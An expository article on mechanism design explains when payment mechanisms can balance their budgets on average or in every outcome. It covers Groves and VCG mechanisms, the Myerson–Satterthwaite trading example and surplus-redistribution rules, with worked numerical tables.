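# Budget balance on average and in every outcome: when a mechanism with payments can fund itself

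## Private information, payments and a trading example

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how a group can reach a good joint decision when each member knows something the others don't. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the survey that accompanied that year's economics prize, uses the standard example of farmers who must share the cost of a common drainage system. Only the individual farmer knows what drier fields are worth to him, and if his share of the cost depends on the value he reports, he has a reason to understate it.

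A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into a decision and a payment for each person. The payments are meant to make honesty worthwhile, but they may not add up to zero, in which case someone outside the group has to put money in or gets to take money out. A designer can require the payments to balance on average over all possible cases (ex ante budget balance) or in every single case (ex post budget balance). Whether the second requirement is much harder to meet depends on what people know about one another, how they feel about risk, and how strong a guarantee of honesty the designer wants.

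### One seller and one buyer

One seller, one buyer and one object are enough to show the problem. The seller will accept no less than c for the object, and the buyer will pay no more than v. Each trader privately knows his or her own number, which economists call the trader's type. Both know that c and v are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the two are independent, so the buyer can't learn anything about c from v. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) uses this case as its worked example.

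If the object changes hands at price p, the buyer's utility is v − p and the seller's is p − c. If there is no trade, both get zero. This assumes that utility is value plus money, which economists call quasilinear utility. Under this assumption, a payment from one trader to the other divides the total gain differently but doesn't change its size. Traders also care only about the average size of a payment, so they are indifferent to a fair gamble.

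The gains from trade are v − c when the object changes hands and zero otherwise, so trade is efficient exactly when v exceeds c. A buyer with value v meets a seller with a lower cost with probability v, and the gap between value and cost then averages v/2, so the expected gain from trade is v²/2. Averaging this over v from 0 to 1 gives 1/6, which is the first best, the most the pair could gain on average if both numbers were public. Half of all pairs should trade, with an average gap of 1/3.

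The buyer's value and the seller's cost are private, so the obvious rule fails. Under that rule, each trader reports a number, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. If both reported honestly, they would get the full average gain of 1/6, and the seller would receive everything the buyer paid. But a buyer with v = 0.8, facing a seller who reports his true cost, earns 0.16 on average by reporting honestly and about 0.21 by reporting 0.53. The trades she loses were worth little to her, and she pays a lower price on the rest. Sellers overstate their costs for the same reason.

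In one equilibrium, where each trader's shading is a best response to the other's, the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12. These formulas apply to any trader who has some chance of trading. The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If v is 0.6 and c is 0.4, they don't trade and forgo a gain of 0.2.

### Reports, honesty and the revelation principle

A game with several rounds of offers, a deadline or a fee for refusing might do better. There are infinitely many such games, but the revelation principle makes it unnecessary to check them one by one. In a direct mechanism, each person just reports a type. The principle is that whatever any game achieves in equilibrium, some direct mechanism also achieves in an equilibrium where everybody reports honestly.

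The proof starts with any equilibrium of any game and constructs a rule that collects everyone's type, works out the move each type would have made in the game, and puts those moves into effect. If someone could gain by reporting a false type to this rule, that person could already have gained in the original game by playing as the false type would have played, which contradicts the assumption that the game was in equilibrium. As Myerson and Satterthwaite put it, a trader who wants to lie to the rule would have wanted "to lie to himself" in the game.

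Applied to the midpoint game, the construction gives a direct mechanism in which the traders report v and c, and trade at a price of (v + c)/3 + 1/6 if v − c is at least 1/4. The formula already includes the shading, so neither trader has a reason to shade further. The same trades are lost as in the midpoint game.

The principle is used mostly in proofs of impossibility. To show that no bargaining procedure can reach some goal, it is enough to show that no honest direct mechanism can. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the philosopher Allan Gibbard with the first version in 1973. Several economists extended it independently in the later 1970s, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general form.

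The revelation principle requires a designer who can credibly promise not to misuse the reports. *Lecture Slides* (Holmstrom, 2016) gives the example of US airport security. In the direct version of a search, travellers would declare their drugs, and officers would overlook any amount that a search would have missed. No agency can credibly promise that, so nobody declares them. The principle also guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium. Others may exist, and the midpoint game has infinitely many, some with no gains from trade.

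How strong a guarantee of honesty is depends on what a person must believe for honesty to be best. With dominant-strategy incentives, telling the truth is best for each person whatever the others report. With Bayesian incentives, it is best on average over the others' types, provided the others are truthful. In the direct version of the midpoint game, for example, a buyer at 0.8 who knows only that c is uniform does best by reporting 0.8. If she found out that the seller had reported 0, she would pay 0.43 for the object by reporting honestly but only 0.25 by reporting 0.25. Her incentive to be honest therefore depends on her not knowing the seller's report and on her having the right odds in mind.

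Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, defined incentive compatibility in 1972 as honest reporting being a dominant strategy. Any mechanism with dominant-strategy incentives also has Bayesian incentives, because a report that is best in every case is best on average. The reverse is not true, as the buyer at 0.8 shows. Holmstrom explains the difference by counting constraints. Dominance imposes a separate condition for each combination of true type, possible lie and reports by the others. The Bayesian version averages over the others' reports, which leaves the designer far more room to move payments around.

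### Paying each person what the others gain

One family of mechanisms gives dominant-strategy incentives and an efficient decision at once. In a Groves mechanism the designer picks the decision with the highest total reported value, and then settles up with each person by this formula:

payment to person i = (the others' total reported value from the decision) − h_i(the others' reports)

A negative result means the person pays. The term h_i can be any amount that does not depend on person i's own report.

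The person's own value from the decision plus this payment equals the decision's total value to everybody, with the others' values taken as reported, minus an amount the person cannot influence. The person therefore wants the decision with the highest total, which is the one the designer's rule picks if the person reports truthfully. Lying cannot leave the person better off, even if everyone else is lying. *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives this argument and adds a theorem by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont that if people's values could take any form, only Groves mechanisms combine an efficient decision with dominant-strategy honesty. This leaves the designer free to choose only the h terms.

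In the trading example, the buyer's payment is based on the seller's value from a trade, −c, and the amount the seller receives is based on the buyer's value, v. With the h terms at zero, they trade when the reported v exceeds the reported c, and the buyer pays c while the seller receives v. If they don't trade, neither pays or receives anything.

Suppose a buyer has v = 0.7. If the seller reports 0.4, she gets the object for 0.4 by reporting truthfully and gains 0.3. Any other report above 0.4 gives the same result, and any report below 0.4 loses her the deal. If the seller reports 0.9, a truthful report leads to no trade and a gain of zero, while a report of 0.95 would make her pay 0.9 for an object worth 0.7 to her. Her report affects only whether she buys, because the seller's report sets the price. Similarly, a seller with a cost of 0.4 receives 0.7 from trading with her, and a higher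 report could lose him the sale but could not raise what he gets.

The buyer with v = 0.7 pays 0.4 and the seller with c = 0.4 receives 0.7. The missing 0.3 has to come from a backer, meaning an outsider with no private information who covers deficits and keeps surpluses. Since trade happens only when v exceeds c, every trade runs a deficit of v − c, which equals the gain from the trade. The deficit averages 1/3 per trade, or 1/6 over all pairs.

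The deficit arises because the rule makes each trader care about the whole gain by giving it to each of them, but the trade produces that gain only once. More generally, Holmstrom states that with n people and the h terms at zero, the deficit is n − 1 times the total value of the decision.

### Where the idea came from

Economists usually call these Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms, after three people who worked on different problems. Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), wanted to fix markets with too few traders for competition to work. He imagined a public agency with the exclusive right to buy and resell a commodity. The agency would collect supply and demand curves from the traders and find the price at which total supply equals total demand. It would then pay each seller more than that price. For the nth unit, a seller would receive the price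 that would have cleared the market if he had supplied only n units. Buyers would get a matching discount. With one buyer, one seller and one unit, these terms reduce to the rule above, in which the buyer pays c and the seller receives v.

Vickrey saw immediately that the agency would pay sellers more than it took in from buyers. That might be acceptable if raising public money had no side effects, but taxes cost money to collect and distort other choices, and he thought it "highly doubtful" that the full scheme could ever be worth it. He also disliked that large firms would get better terms than small ones and that firms would have a reason to merge.

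He also looked for a cheaper version, but every change that cut the cost seemed either to need outside knowledge of the true price or to give traders a reason to misreport again. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit him with showing that a mechanism cannot combine honesty as a dominant strategy, efficiency and freedom from subsidy. Vickrey's own wording is more tentative ("it seems"), but his observation was right.

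Clarke's *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971) addresses the problem for goods that everybody shares. Each person pays a fixed charge plus a variable charge that depends on how his or her own demand affects output. The others' reported demands determine the fixed charge, so nobody can lower it by misreporting. Contributions always equal or exceed the cost, so any imbalance is a surplus. Clarke expected this surplus to be trivial in groups of any substantial size. With more than ten people, and a typical gap of ten percent between the price society assigns a person and the price the formula yields, he estimated it at no more than 0.05 percent of the cost.

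In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considered a conglomerate whose head depends on reports from division managers. The head pays each manager the payoff the head expects from all the other divisions, less a constant that Groves likened to a franchise price. Groves proved that honest reporting is then an equilibrium; textbooks now present the idea through the dominance argument above. He gave the budget little attention. In a footnote about a profit-sharing scheme, he remarked that the pay need not add up to any particular share of the firm's profit, since one could treat it as a set of "success indicators" instead of money.

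A market can't take that way out, because the seller wants cash.

### Could the traders cover the loss themselves?

A flat entry fee doesn't change the traders' incentive to report honestly, because a constant can be part of the h term. The average loss is 1/6, so a fee of 1/12 from each trader would cover it on average. Whether the traders would pay depends on when they have to decide.

The participation constraint requires that nobody expect to lose by joining, and its versions differ only in timing. If the traders sign up before learning their own types (the ex ante constraint), each expects to gain 1/6 from the Groves rule and pays a fee of 1/12, for a net gain of 1/12. If they sign up knowing their own type but not the other's (the interim constraint), a buyer with value v expects to gain v²/2 before the fee. That is less than 1/12 for any v below about 0.41, so those buyers stay out,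 as do sellers with costs above about 0.59. The ex post constraint is stricter still, requiring that nobody lose once both types are known. The fee violates it whenever there is no trade, because both traders have paid and gained nothing. Without the fee, the Groves rule meets all three constraints.

Myerson and Satterthwaite adopt the interim version because people who sit down to bargain already know what the object is worth to them. They prove that no other way of charging such traders would close the gap either. The labels vary slightly in the literature, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences at one point calls the interim constraint "ex ante".

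Levin (2009), in *VCG Mechanisms*, says a natural aim for a trading platform is that sellers receive exactly what buyers pay, perhaps minus a fee. Such a platform has no outside funding, so who pays the difference between v and c, and must the money be available on every trade or only on average?

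## Balance on average and balance in every outcome

Whether the money has to be there on every trade or only on average depends on one quantity, the sum of everybody's payments. Let t stand for an outcome, which is one combination of everyone's types. Let p_i(t) be what person i pays in that outcome, counted as negative if the person receives money. The balance is then

S(t) = p_1(t) + p_2(t) + ... + p_n(t)

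A positive S(t) is a surplus that someone outside the group collects, and a negative one is a deficit that someone outside has to cover. Under the plain Groves rule in the trading example, S(t) is c − v when the object is traded and zero otherwise, so it is never positive.

A designer can demand that the balance be exactly zero or only that it never fall below zero, and can impose either demand on each outcome or just on the average. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, define all four combinations:

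| | Exact | No deficit |
|---|---|---|
| In every outcome (ex post) | S(t) = 0 for every t | S(t) ≥ 0 for every t |
| On average (ex ante) | E[S] = 0 | E[S] ≥ 0 |

E[S] is the average of S over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Many authors write "strong" for exact balance and "weak" for no deficit, while "budget balance" without a qualifier often means that S is exactly zero in every outcome. Sign conventions also vary. In *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2004) count what people receive instead of what they pay, so a deficit is a positive number.

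A mechanism whose balance is zero in every outcome meets all four requirements. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) proves this in one step, by averaging the balance over outcomes. A mechanism that breaks even on average may still run large deficits in some outcomes, offset by surpluses in others. A mechanism that never runs a deficit may not break even on average, because it might always leave a surplus. But a mechanism that does both must have a balance of zero in every outcome (leaving aside outcomes of probability zero), because any surplus would make the average positive.

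When the budget only has to balance on average, the difference between requiring exact balance and requiring no deficit hardly matters. If a mechanism has an expected surplus of 0.1, the designer can hand out 0.1 as a fixed payment. For this reason, Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) treat the two requirements as trivially equivalent in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (2026) uses a similar argument for one seller and several buyers. A mechanism that keeps an expected surplus can always be improved by giving the money to the seller, which helps him and hurts no buyer.

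A mechanism that balances on average may not balance in every outcome, because the surplus depends on what people report. The pivotal mechanism, Clarke's version of the Groves mechanism, shows this dependence. Each person pays for the loss that his or her presence causes the others. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) contrasts it with Groves mechanisms in general, which may run deficits. In the trading example, a buyer who gets the object pays c. A seller who keeps it pays v, because the buyer has gone without, and a seller who gives it up receives nothing. The surplus is the smaller of v and c, which averages 1/3 and is never negative, so the mechanism needs no outside money, although no seller would take part voluntarily.

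If the designer returns half of that surplus to each trader, the refund can give a buyer a reason to lie. A buyer with v = 0.5 who faces a seller at 0.8 gets 0.25 back if she reports honestly and 0.35 if she reports 0.7.

### Terms that sound alike

A trading mechanism is ex post efficient if, in every outcome, the object ends up with whoever values it more. Shoham and Leyton-Brown define efficiency from people's values alone and disregard the payments. The Groves rule is therefore ex post efficient even though it runs a deficit on every trade. The midpoint game always balances its budget, but it is not ex post efficient because the traders miss every trade with a total gain of less than 1/4.

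If we count only what the traders keep, and nobody outside adds money, a mechanism can achieve the first best only when its payments balance exactly in every outcome. This is because, as Babaioff and colleagues explain, any part of the buyer's payment that doesn't reach the seller is lost to both.

Singer (2010), in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms*, studied a spending cap, where an auctioneer buys from sellers with private costs and can pay them at most a budget B in total. Eden, Goldner and colleagues (2026), in *From Welfare to Utility*, distinguish a hard cap (ex post budget feasibility), under which payments stay within B for every combination of reported costs, from a soft cap (ex ante budget feasibility), under which only the expected total must. Here too the ex post version is harder. They solve the soft-cap problem exactly for a buyer who wants the most value net of payments. For the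 hard cap, they give a simple posted-price mechanism that guarantees a fifth of the best possible result. Unlike budget balance, a spending cap doesn't require payments to sellers to match anyone's contributions, because the buyer already has the money.

Deposit insurance, which repays bank customers when their bank fails, also uses the terms "ex ante" and "ex post", but for when the money is collected. The International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI, 2025) defines ex ante funding as regular contributions that banks make before any of them fails, and ex post funding as money collected from banks only after a failure. Either arrangement could break even on average, but a fund built in advance may be too large or too small when a failure comes, while a levy raised afterwards can match the loss exactly.

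### A fee of 1/12 from each trader

The fixed fee shows how far apart the two requirements can be. Each trader pays 1/12 whether or not they trade, on top of the Groves rule. If they don't trade, the backer collects 1/6. If they do, the buyer pays c + 1/12 and the seller receives v − 1/12, so

S = (c + 1/12) − (v − 1/12) = 1/6 − (v − c)

In both cases the balance is 1/6 minus the gains from trade. Since those gains average 1/6, the expected balance is exactly zero. Four possible pairs show how much it varies:

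| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.083 | −0.083 | +0.167 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.517 | +0.067 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.483 | 0.617 | −0.133 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.917 | −0.833 |

The balance is negative when v exceeds c by more than 1/6. On a square of all possible pairs, with v along one side and c along the other, these pairs fill a right triangle whose two short sides are 5/6 long. The probability of a negative balance is the triangle's area, (5/6)²/2 = 25/72, or about 35 percent. When the backer loses money, it loses 5/18 on average, about 0.28. It can collect at most 1/6 from a pair and lose at most 5/6.

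### Who holds the difference

The backer collects small sums often and pays out larger ones less often, much as an insurer does. Athey and Miller (2007), in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, describe balance on average as actuarially fair insurance from an institution such as a bank. In the fee example, the backer needs up to 5/6 in cash for a single pair, but a backer that serves many pairs can use the surpluses from some to cover the losses from others.

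The backer must also keep its promise when doing so loses money. Lamba (2022), in *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade*, studies an intermediary who subsidises two traders in bad times and takes a surplus in good ones. Lamba argues that balance on average requires a very strong commitment from this intermediary, who may reach a point where continuing means an expected loss. The same problem arises even in a single trade: once a buyer has reported 1 and a seller 0, the backer owes a net 5/6 and would rather cancel the deal.

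Athey and Miller point out that balance on average depends on the assumed distribution of values, while balance in every outcome does not. Suppose the designer sets the fees at 1/12, but buyers' values are uniformly distributed between 1/2 and 1. The average gain from trade is then 7/24, and the backer loses 1/8 per pair on average. The traders would still report honestly, so their behaviour would not correct the error.

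When the budget balances exactly in every outcome, no backer makes up any difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives, so the seller can receive more in an outcome only if the buyer pays more in it. This ties the two traders' incentives together, because any payment that rewards one for honesty changes the other's payment.

d'Aspremont and Crémer (2024), in *Bayesian implementation, efficiency, and independence classes*, call a mechanism of this kind self-supporting. They also allow the payments to add up to a constant other than zero, and their results hardly change. An outsider then pays or collects the same amount whatever people report. A government that gives the traders a flat 0.1 in every outcome does subsidise them, but it knows the bill in advance and takes on no risk. The trouble with a backer's bill in the fee example is that it depends on v and c.

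If a mechanism only has to avoid a deficit in every outcome, an outsider may end up with a surplus. Babaioff and colleagues call this money burned when counting only the traders' welfare. It seems odd to call it lost if the outsider is a government that would otherwise have raised the same sum in taxes. A surplus usually leaves the traders worse off, but under dominant-strategy incentives a designer can sometimes make them better off by deliberately leaving a surplus.

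### Signing before or after learning one's type

Budget balance and participation are separate constraints, and the fee scheme breaks even on average but fails the interim participation constraint. The two still affect each other, because the traders who refuse to participate are those least likely to trade, and their fees were covering everyone else's deficits.

The scheme breaks even on average when everybody joins, but it loses money if traders know their own types and may refuse. Nobody pays anything if either trader refuses. In equilibrium, buyers with values of at least 1/3 and sellers with costs of at most 2/3 sign up. A buyer with a value of exactly 1/3 has an even chance of facing a seller with a lower cost, in which case she gains 1/6 on average, so her expected gain of 1/12 just covers the fee. (The cut-off is lower than the 0.41 that applies when every seller joins, because the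 sellers who sign up have lower costs.) Among pairs who sign up, the gains from trade average 25/72 instead of 1/6, so the backer loses the difference, which is 13/72 or about 0.18 per pair.

When people commit themselves before they learn their types, fixed fees can always balance the budget on average. If a mechanism in which honesty is best has an average deficit of D, charging each of the n participants D/n brings the expected balance to −D + D = 0 without changing anyone's incentives.

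Fixed fees can also meet the ex ante participation constraint. Once the budget balances on average, the participants' expected gains add up to the expected value of the decisions. This total can't be negative if the decisions are efficient and doing nothing is always an option worth zero to everyone. The designer can then divide the total fee among the participants so that nobody expects to lose. In the trading example, any two fees that add up to 1/6 work if neither exceeds the 1/6 that each trader expects to gain from the Groves rule.

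This argument does not depend on how the types are related. d'Aspremont and colleagues note that balancing the budget on average needs no condition on what people believe about one another, and they cite a 1982 theorem by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. Suppose that half the time the seller's cost happens to equal the buyer's value, and otherwise the two are independent. A buyer can now infer something about the seller's cost from her own value. The average deficit falls to 1/12 and the fee to 1/24, but the rest of the argument is unchanged.

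Early signing is realistic in some settings. d'Aspremont and colleagues mention agreements to reduce pollution, joint research ventures and contracts between firms and their suppliers, where the parties sign before they learn the details that matter. A government can also require participation, for instance from everyone who lives in a certain place. Otherwise the contract has to be binding, because traders with poor prospects would leave as soon as they learned their types.

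Early signing isn't enough to guarantee exact balance in every outcome. For that, d'Aspremont and colleagues need a condition on beliefs, because the payments that close the gap must now vary with the outcome, which the designer learns only from the participants' own reports.

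## Why dominant strategies rule out exact balance

A mechanism with dominant-strategy incentives generally can't make the efficient decision and also balance its budget in every outcome. This section assumes that nobody can refuse to join, as when a city decides something for all its residents, so the result doesn't depend on voluntary participation.

An efficient mechanism in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy has to use Groves payments. Only the h terms are then free, and in most problems no choice of them makes the payments add up to zero in every outcome.

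### Only Groves payments work

In the trading example, suppose the seller reports c. All the buyer's reports that lead to a trade must cost her the same amount, because otherwise she would always choose the cheapest of them. The same is true of her reports that lead to no trade, so her payment takes only two values. The difference between them is the price of getting the object, which must be exactly c. If it were higher, a buyer with a value between c and the price would understate her value to avoid a trade that should happen. If it were lower, a buyer with a value between the price and c would overstate her value to get a trade that shouldn't. Her payment is therefore a Groves payment, in which the designer can choose only what she pays when there is no trade, and that amount may depend on c but not on her own report.

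Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved the general version, in which people's values can take any form. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that the result usually still holds when the designer knows something about those values, for instance that each extra metre of road is worth less than the last. Such knowledge leaves fewer possible lies to guard against, which might have allowed other payments to work. Holmström's proof needs only that any possible valuation can change smoothly into any other through valuations that are also possible. At every point on such a path, the honest report has to maximise the group's total value, because the decision is efficient. Because honesty is a dominant strategy, the honest report also has to maximise the total value plus whatever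 the scheme adds to the plain Groves payment. Both hold only if the added amount is constant along the path, so it can't depend on the person's own report.

Gaps between types leave room for payments other than Groves payments. If the buyer's value can only be 0.1 or 0.8 and the seller's cost only 0.2 or 0.9, a fixed price of 0.5 produces a trade exactly when there should be one, and the budget balances. But Holmström concluded that if a person's valuation can vary continuously, a designer who wants dominant strategies is, for all practical purposes, limited to Groves payments. He called this a negative result because those payments need not add up to zero, and he suggested Bayesian incentives as a possible solution.

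### A test for balance

With the h terms at zero, a Groves mechanism runs a deficit of n − 1 times the total value. If W(t) is the total value of the efficient decision in outcome t, the balance with the h terms included is

S(t) = h_1 + h_2 + ... + h_n − (n − 1)W(t)

The balance can therefore be zero in every outcome only if (n − 1)W is a sum of n terms, one for each person, that don't depend on that person's type. Mitra (2001), in *Incomplete Information and Multiple Machine Queueing Problems*, derives this condition and credits a more general version to Holmström's 1977 work. According to *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, the condition stays the same even when some participants haven't thought of possibilities that others know about.

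With one buyer and one seller, W(v, c) would have to equal a(c) + b(v), where a and b are any two functions. Now take the four extreme pairs, in which each number is 0 or 1, and compute

W(1, 0) − W(0, 0) − W(1, 1) + W(0, 1)

If W split in this way, the sum would be zero, because a(0), a(1), b(0) and b(1) would each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. But only the first pair allows any gain from trade, so the sum is 1.

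The h terms therefore only move the imbalance around. The three versions of the Groves mechanism described so far have these balances at the four extremes:

| Buyer's value, seller's cost | Plain Groves rule | With a fee of 1/12 each | Pivotal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | −1 | −0.83 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | +0.17 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | +0.17 | +1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | +0.17 | 0 |

In each column, the first balance minus the second, minus the third, plus the fourth equals −1. The result is −1 for every Groves mechanism, so whatever fees the designer sets, the budget is out of balance by at least 1/4 at one or more of these four pairs.

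The extremes almost never occur, but less extreme pairs cause the same problem. With buyer values of 0.7 and 0.3 and seller costs of 0.2 and 0.6, the sum is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.3. The sum is above zero for any two buyer values and two seller costs if trade is efficient between the higher-value buyer and the lower-cost seller but not between the lower-value buyer and the higher-cost seller. Balance fails because the efficient decision depends on both reports. If every buyer's value were above 0.6 and every seller's cost below 0.4, trade would always be efficient, and a fixed price of 0.5 would balance the budget.

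A lemma by the economist Mark Walker, which Mitra uses, extends the test to any number of people. Give each person two possible types, and add up W over all the combinations, with a plus sign if an even number of people have their second type and a minus sign if an odd number do. Each h_i cancels, because it doesn't change when person i's type does, so balance requires a sum of zero. Suppose n people compete for one ticket, which is worth either 0 or 1 to each of them. Then W is 1 unless everybody's value is 0, and the sum is 1 or −1, so exact balance is impossible however many people compete.

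### How general the impossibility is

Laffont and Maskin (1980) note in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* that Green and Laffont, Leonid Hurwicz, and Walker each gave a different proof in the mid-1970s that balanced Groves mechanisms don't exist in general. Laffont and Maskin show that no efficient mechanism with dominant strategies balances exactly for two people and a public good that can vary in amount. Their result requires that each person can always shift the decision a little by changing their report, and that a technical condition on curvature holds.

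These results don't show how often a given mechanism fails. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions*, found that for a broad class of problems the failure occurs "virtually everywhere". Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended this to ordinary exchange of goods among any number of consumers. They showed that if the participants can't be separated into groups with no potential conflict of interest between them, every continuous mechanism with dominant strategies gives a wasteful result on an "open dense" set of preferences. This means that close to any combination of preferences there is one where the mechanism fails, and it still fails if those preferences change slightly.

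An open dense set can have a low probability, so the theorem doesn't show that failures are frequent or costly. It also doesn't cover mechanisms with discontinuous decisions. One example is a fixed price of 1/2 in the trading example, where a tiny change in v can switch a trade on or off. This mechanism always balances and gives the efficient decision for three pairs in four.

An imbalance also gives the participants a reason to conspire against the backer who covers it. Under the plain Groves rule, a buyer with a value of 0.7 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 have a joint gain of 0.6 if they report honestly. If they agree to report 1 and 0, the buyer pays nothing, the seller receives 1, and their joint gain rises to 1.3 at the backer's expense. Laffont and Maskin prove that, for smooth problems of the kind they study, an efficient mechanism with dominant strategies is safe from collusion by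 the whole group only if its payments add up to a constant. Balance would remove this incentive for the whole group, but smaller groups could still collude.

### When exact balance is possible

The simplest exception arises when everybody knows one participant's type. That person's h term can depend on every uncertain report, so it can offset any surplus or deficit from the other payments. If the seller's cost is publicly known to be 0.4, the buyer can have the object for 0.4, all of which goes to the seller. The budget also balances when a state with no private information auctions a licence and keeps the proceeds.

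Groves and Loeb (1975), in *Incentives and public inputs*, found a more surprising exception, which needs at least three people. Suppose three neighbours choose the length K of a shared footpath, and person i values it at θ_i K − K²/2. Person i's favourite length is then θ_i, and the efficient length is the average of the three favourites. The total value works out as

W = (θ_1 + θ_2 + θ_3)²/6

Multiplying this out gives only squares, such as θ_1², and products of two types, such as θ_1θ_2. No term involves all three types, so the designer can put each product in the h term of the neighbour whose type it omits. With only two neighbours, θ_1θ_2 involves both of their types, so neither neighbour's h term can include it.

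If the favourite lengths are 1, 2 and 3, the path has length 2. In one balanced set of payments, the first and third neighbours each pay 1/6 and the second receives 1/3. The third neighbour's gain is 4 − 1/6, or about 3.83. If she claimed a favourite length of 6, the path would grow to 3, but she would pay about 2.17 and her gain would fall to about 2.33.

The quadratic exception disappears if each person's private number multiplies K² instead of K, as in the values K − θ_i K² that Laffont and Maskin consider. The total value is then n²/4 divided by the sum of all the types, which can't be split into terms that each leave out one person's type. They checked several other families of preferences, found that none allowed balance, and conjectured that the quadratic case was the only interesting exception. However, Liu and Tian (1999), in *A characterization of the existence of optimal dominant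 strategy mechanisms*, found new families that permit balance and gave a condition that becomes looser as the group grows.

Queues are another exception, for much the same reason. Suppose one clerk serves people one at a time, and each person privately knows their own cost of waiting one period. The efficient order serves those with the highest costs first. In any pair, the person with the lower cost waits for the other, so the total cost of waiting is the sum, over all pairs, of the lower of the two costs. With three or more people, each pair leaves somebody out, so the designer can balance the budget exactly, as Mitra and Arunava Sen showed in 1998. Mitra's later paper allows more general waiting costs and several clerks. Balance is impossible if the number of clerks is even, or if there are more customers than clerks but no more than twice as many. In all other cases, balance is possible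 for some types of waiting cost.

### Handing back the surplus

If none of these exceptions applies, a designer who wants efficient decisions and no deficits must accept a surplus in some outcomes. The pivotal mechanism often leaves a large one. If p identical objects go to the p people who value them most, each winner pays the highest losing value, so the surplus is p times that value, as *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2014) explains. Discarding this money can cost more than the efficient decision is worth. Mitra recounts that Groves and John Ledyard raised this objection in 1977 with a simple model in which majority voting may leave people better off than a Groves mechanism.

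The designer can return some of the money if each person's rebate depends only on the others' reports. Martin Bailey and Ruggiero Cavallo proposed a rule of this kind. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) describes a general form in which the mechanism calculates the smallest surplus that could arise given the others' reports and pays each person 1/n of that amount. The actual surplus is at least as large as each of these minimums, so the rebates can't add up to more than the surplus.

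Suppose four friends value a ticket that belongs to none of them at 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The first friend gets the ticket and pays 0.6. Each friend then gets a rebate of a quarter of the smallest surplus possible given the other three friends' values, which is the second-highest of those values. That value is 0.5 for the first two friends and 0.6 for the last two, so the rebates total 0.55 and 0.05 is left.

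The rule does worst when only two people want the ticket. If the friends valued it at 0.9, 0.6, 0 and 0, only half of the 0.6 would go back. Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer sought the rule that returns the largest possible share of the surplus in the worst case, while Hervé Moulin sought to minimise the worst-case ratio between the surplus and the value of the efficient allocation. In 2009 they independently arrived at the same mechanism for the case where nobody may lose by taking part. With four people and one object, each person gets 2/7 of the second-highest value among the others, minus 1/7 of the third-highest.

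| Value of the ticket | Payment | Bailey–Cavallo rebate | Guo–Conitzer and Moulin rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.143 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.550 | 0.471 |

The second rule returns less here, but it never returns less than 4/7 of the surplus, or 57 percent. With one object and n people, its guaranteed share is 1 − (n − 1)/(2^(n−1) − 1), while Bailey and Cavallo's rule guarantees (n − 2)/n:

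| Number of people | Bailey–Cavallo | Guo–Conitzer and Moulin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 57% |
| 5 | 60% | 73% |
| 10 | 80% | 98% |

A rule with a better guarantee can return less on average. If four people's values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average surplus is 0.6. The Bailey–Cavallo rule returns an average of 0.5 out of that 0.6, while the rule with the better guarantee returns only about 0.43. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to search for rules with the highest average rebates that never exceed the money collected.

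### Giving up some efficiency instead

The four friends could also balance their budget exactly by excluding one of them from the contest. The other three compete for the ticket, the winner pays the second-highest of their three values, and the excluded friend keeps the money. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, and no money leaves the group. The only loss comes when the excluded friend values the ticket most.

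With uniform values, the winner's value averages 3/4 under this scheme, compared with 4/5 if all four compete, so the friends together lose 0.05 on average. Under the Bailey–Cavallo rule they lose 0.1, the average amount the rule doesn't return. For any number of people with uniform values, the loss from exclusion is exactly half the loss under the Bailey–Cavallo rule. The friends would probably have to draw lots for the excluded place, because it is worth 1/2 on average, while competing is worth 1/12. When honesty must be a dominant strategy, insisting on the efficient decision can therefore leave people worse off than accepting a slightly inefficient decision with exact balance.

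Exclusion is only one way to give up some efficiency, and others may do better. *Open problem* (2026) discusses how to compute the best deterministic mechanism, meaning one without lotteries, that balances the budget exactly. The question was still open in October 2026.

### Rebates for public projects

Balancing the budget is harder for a public project than for an auction, because the right decision depends on the sum of everyone's values. According to *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2008), the Bailey–Cavallo rule returns none of the payments in some settings more general than single-item auctions.

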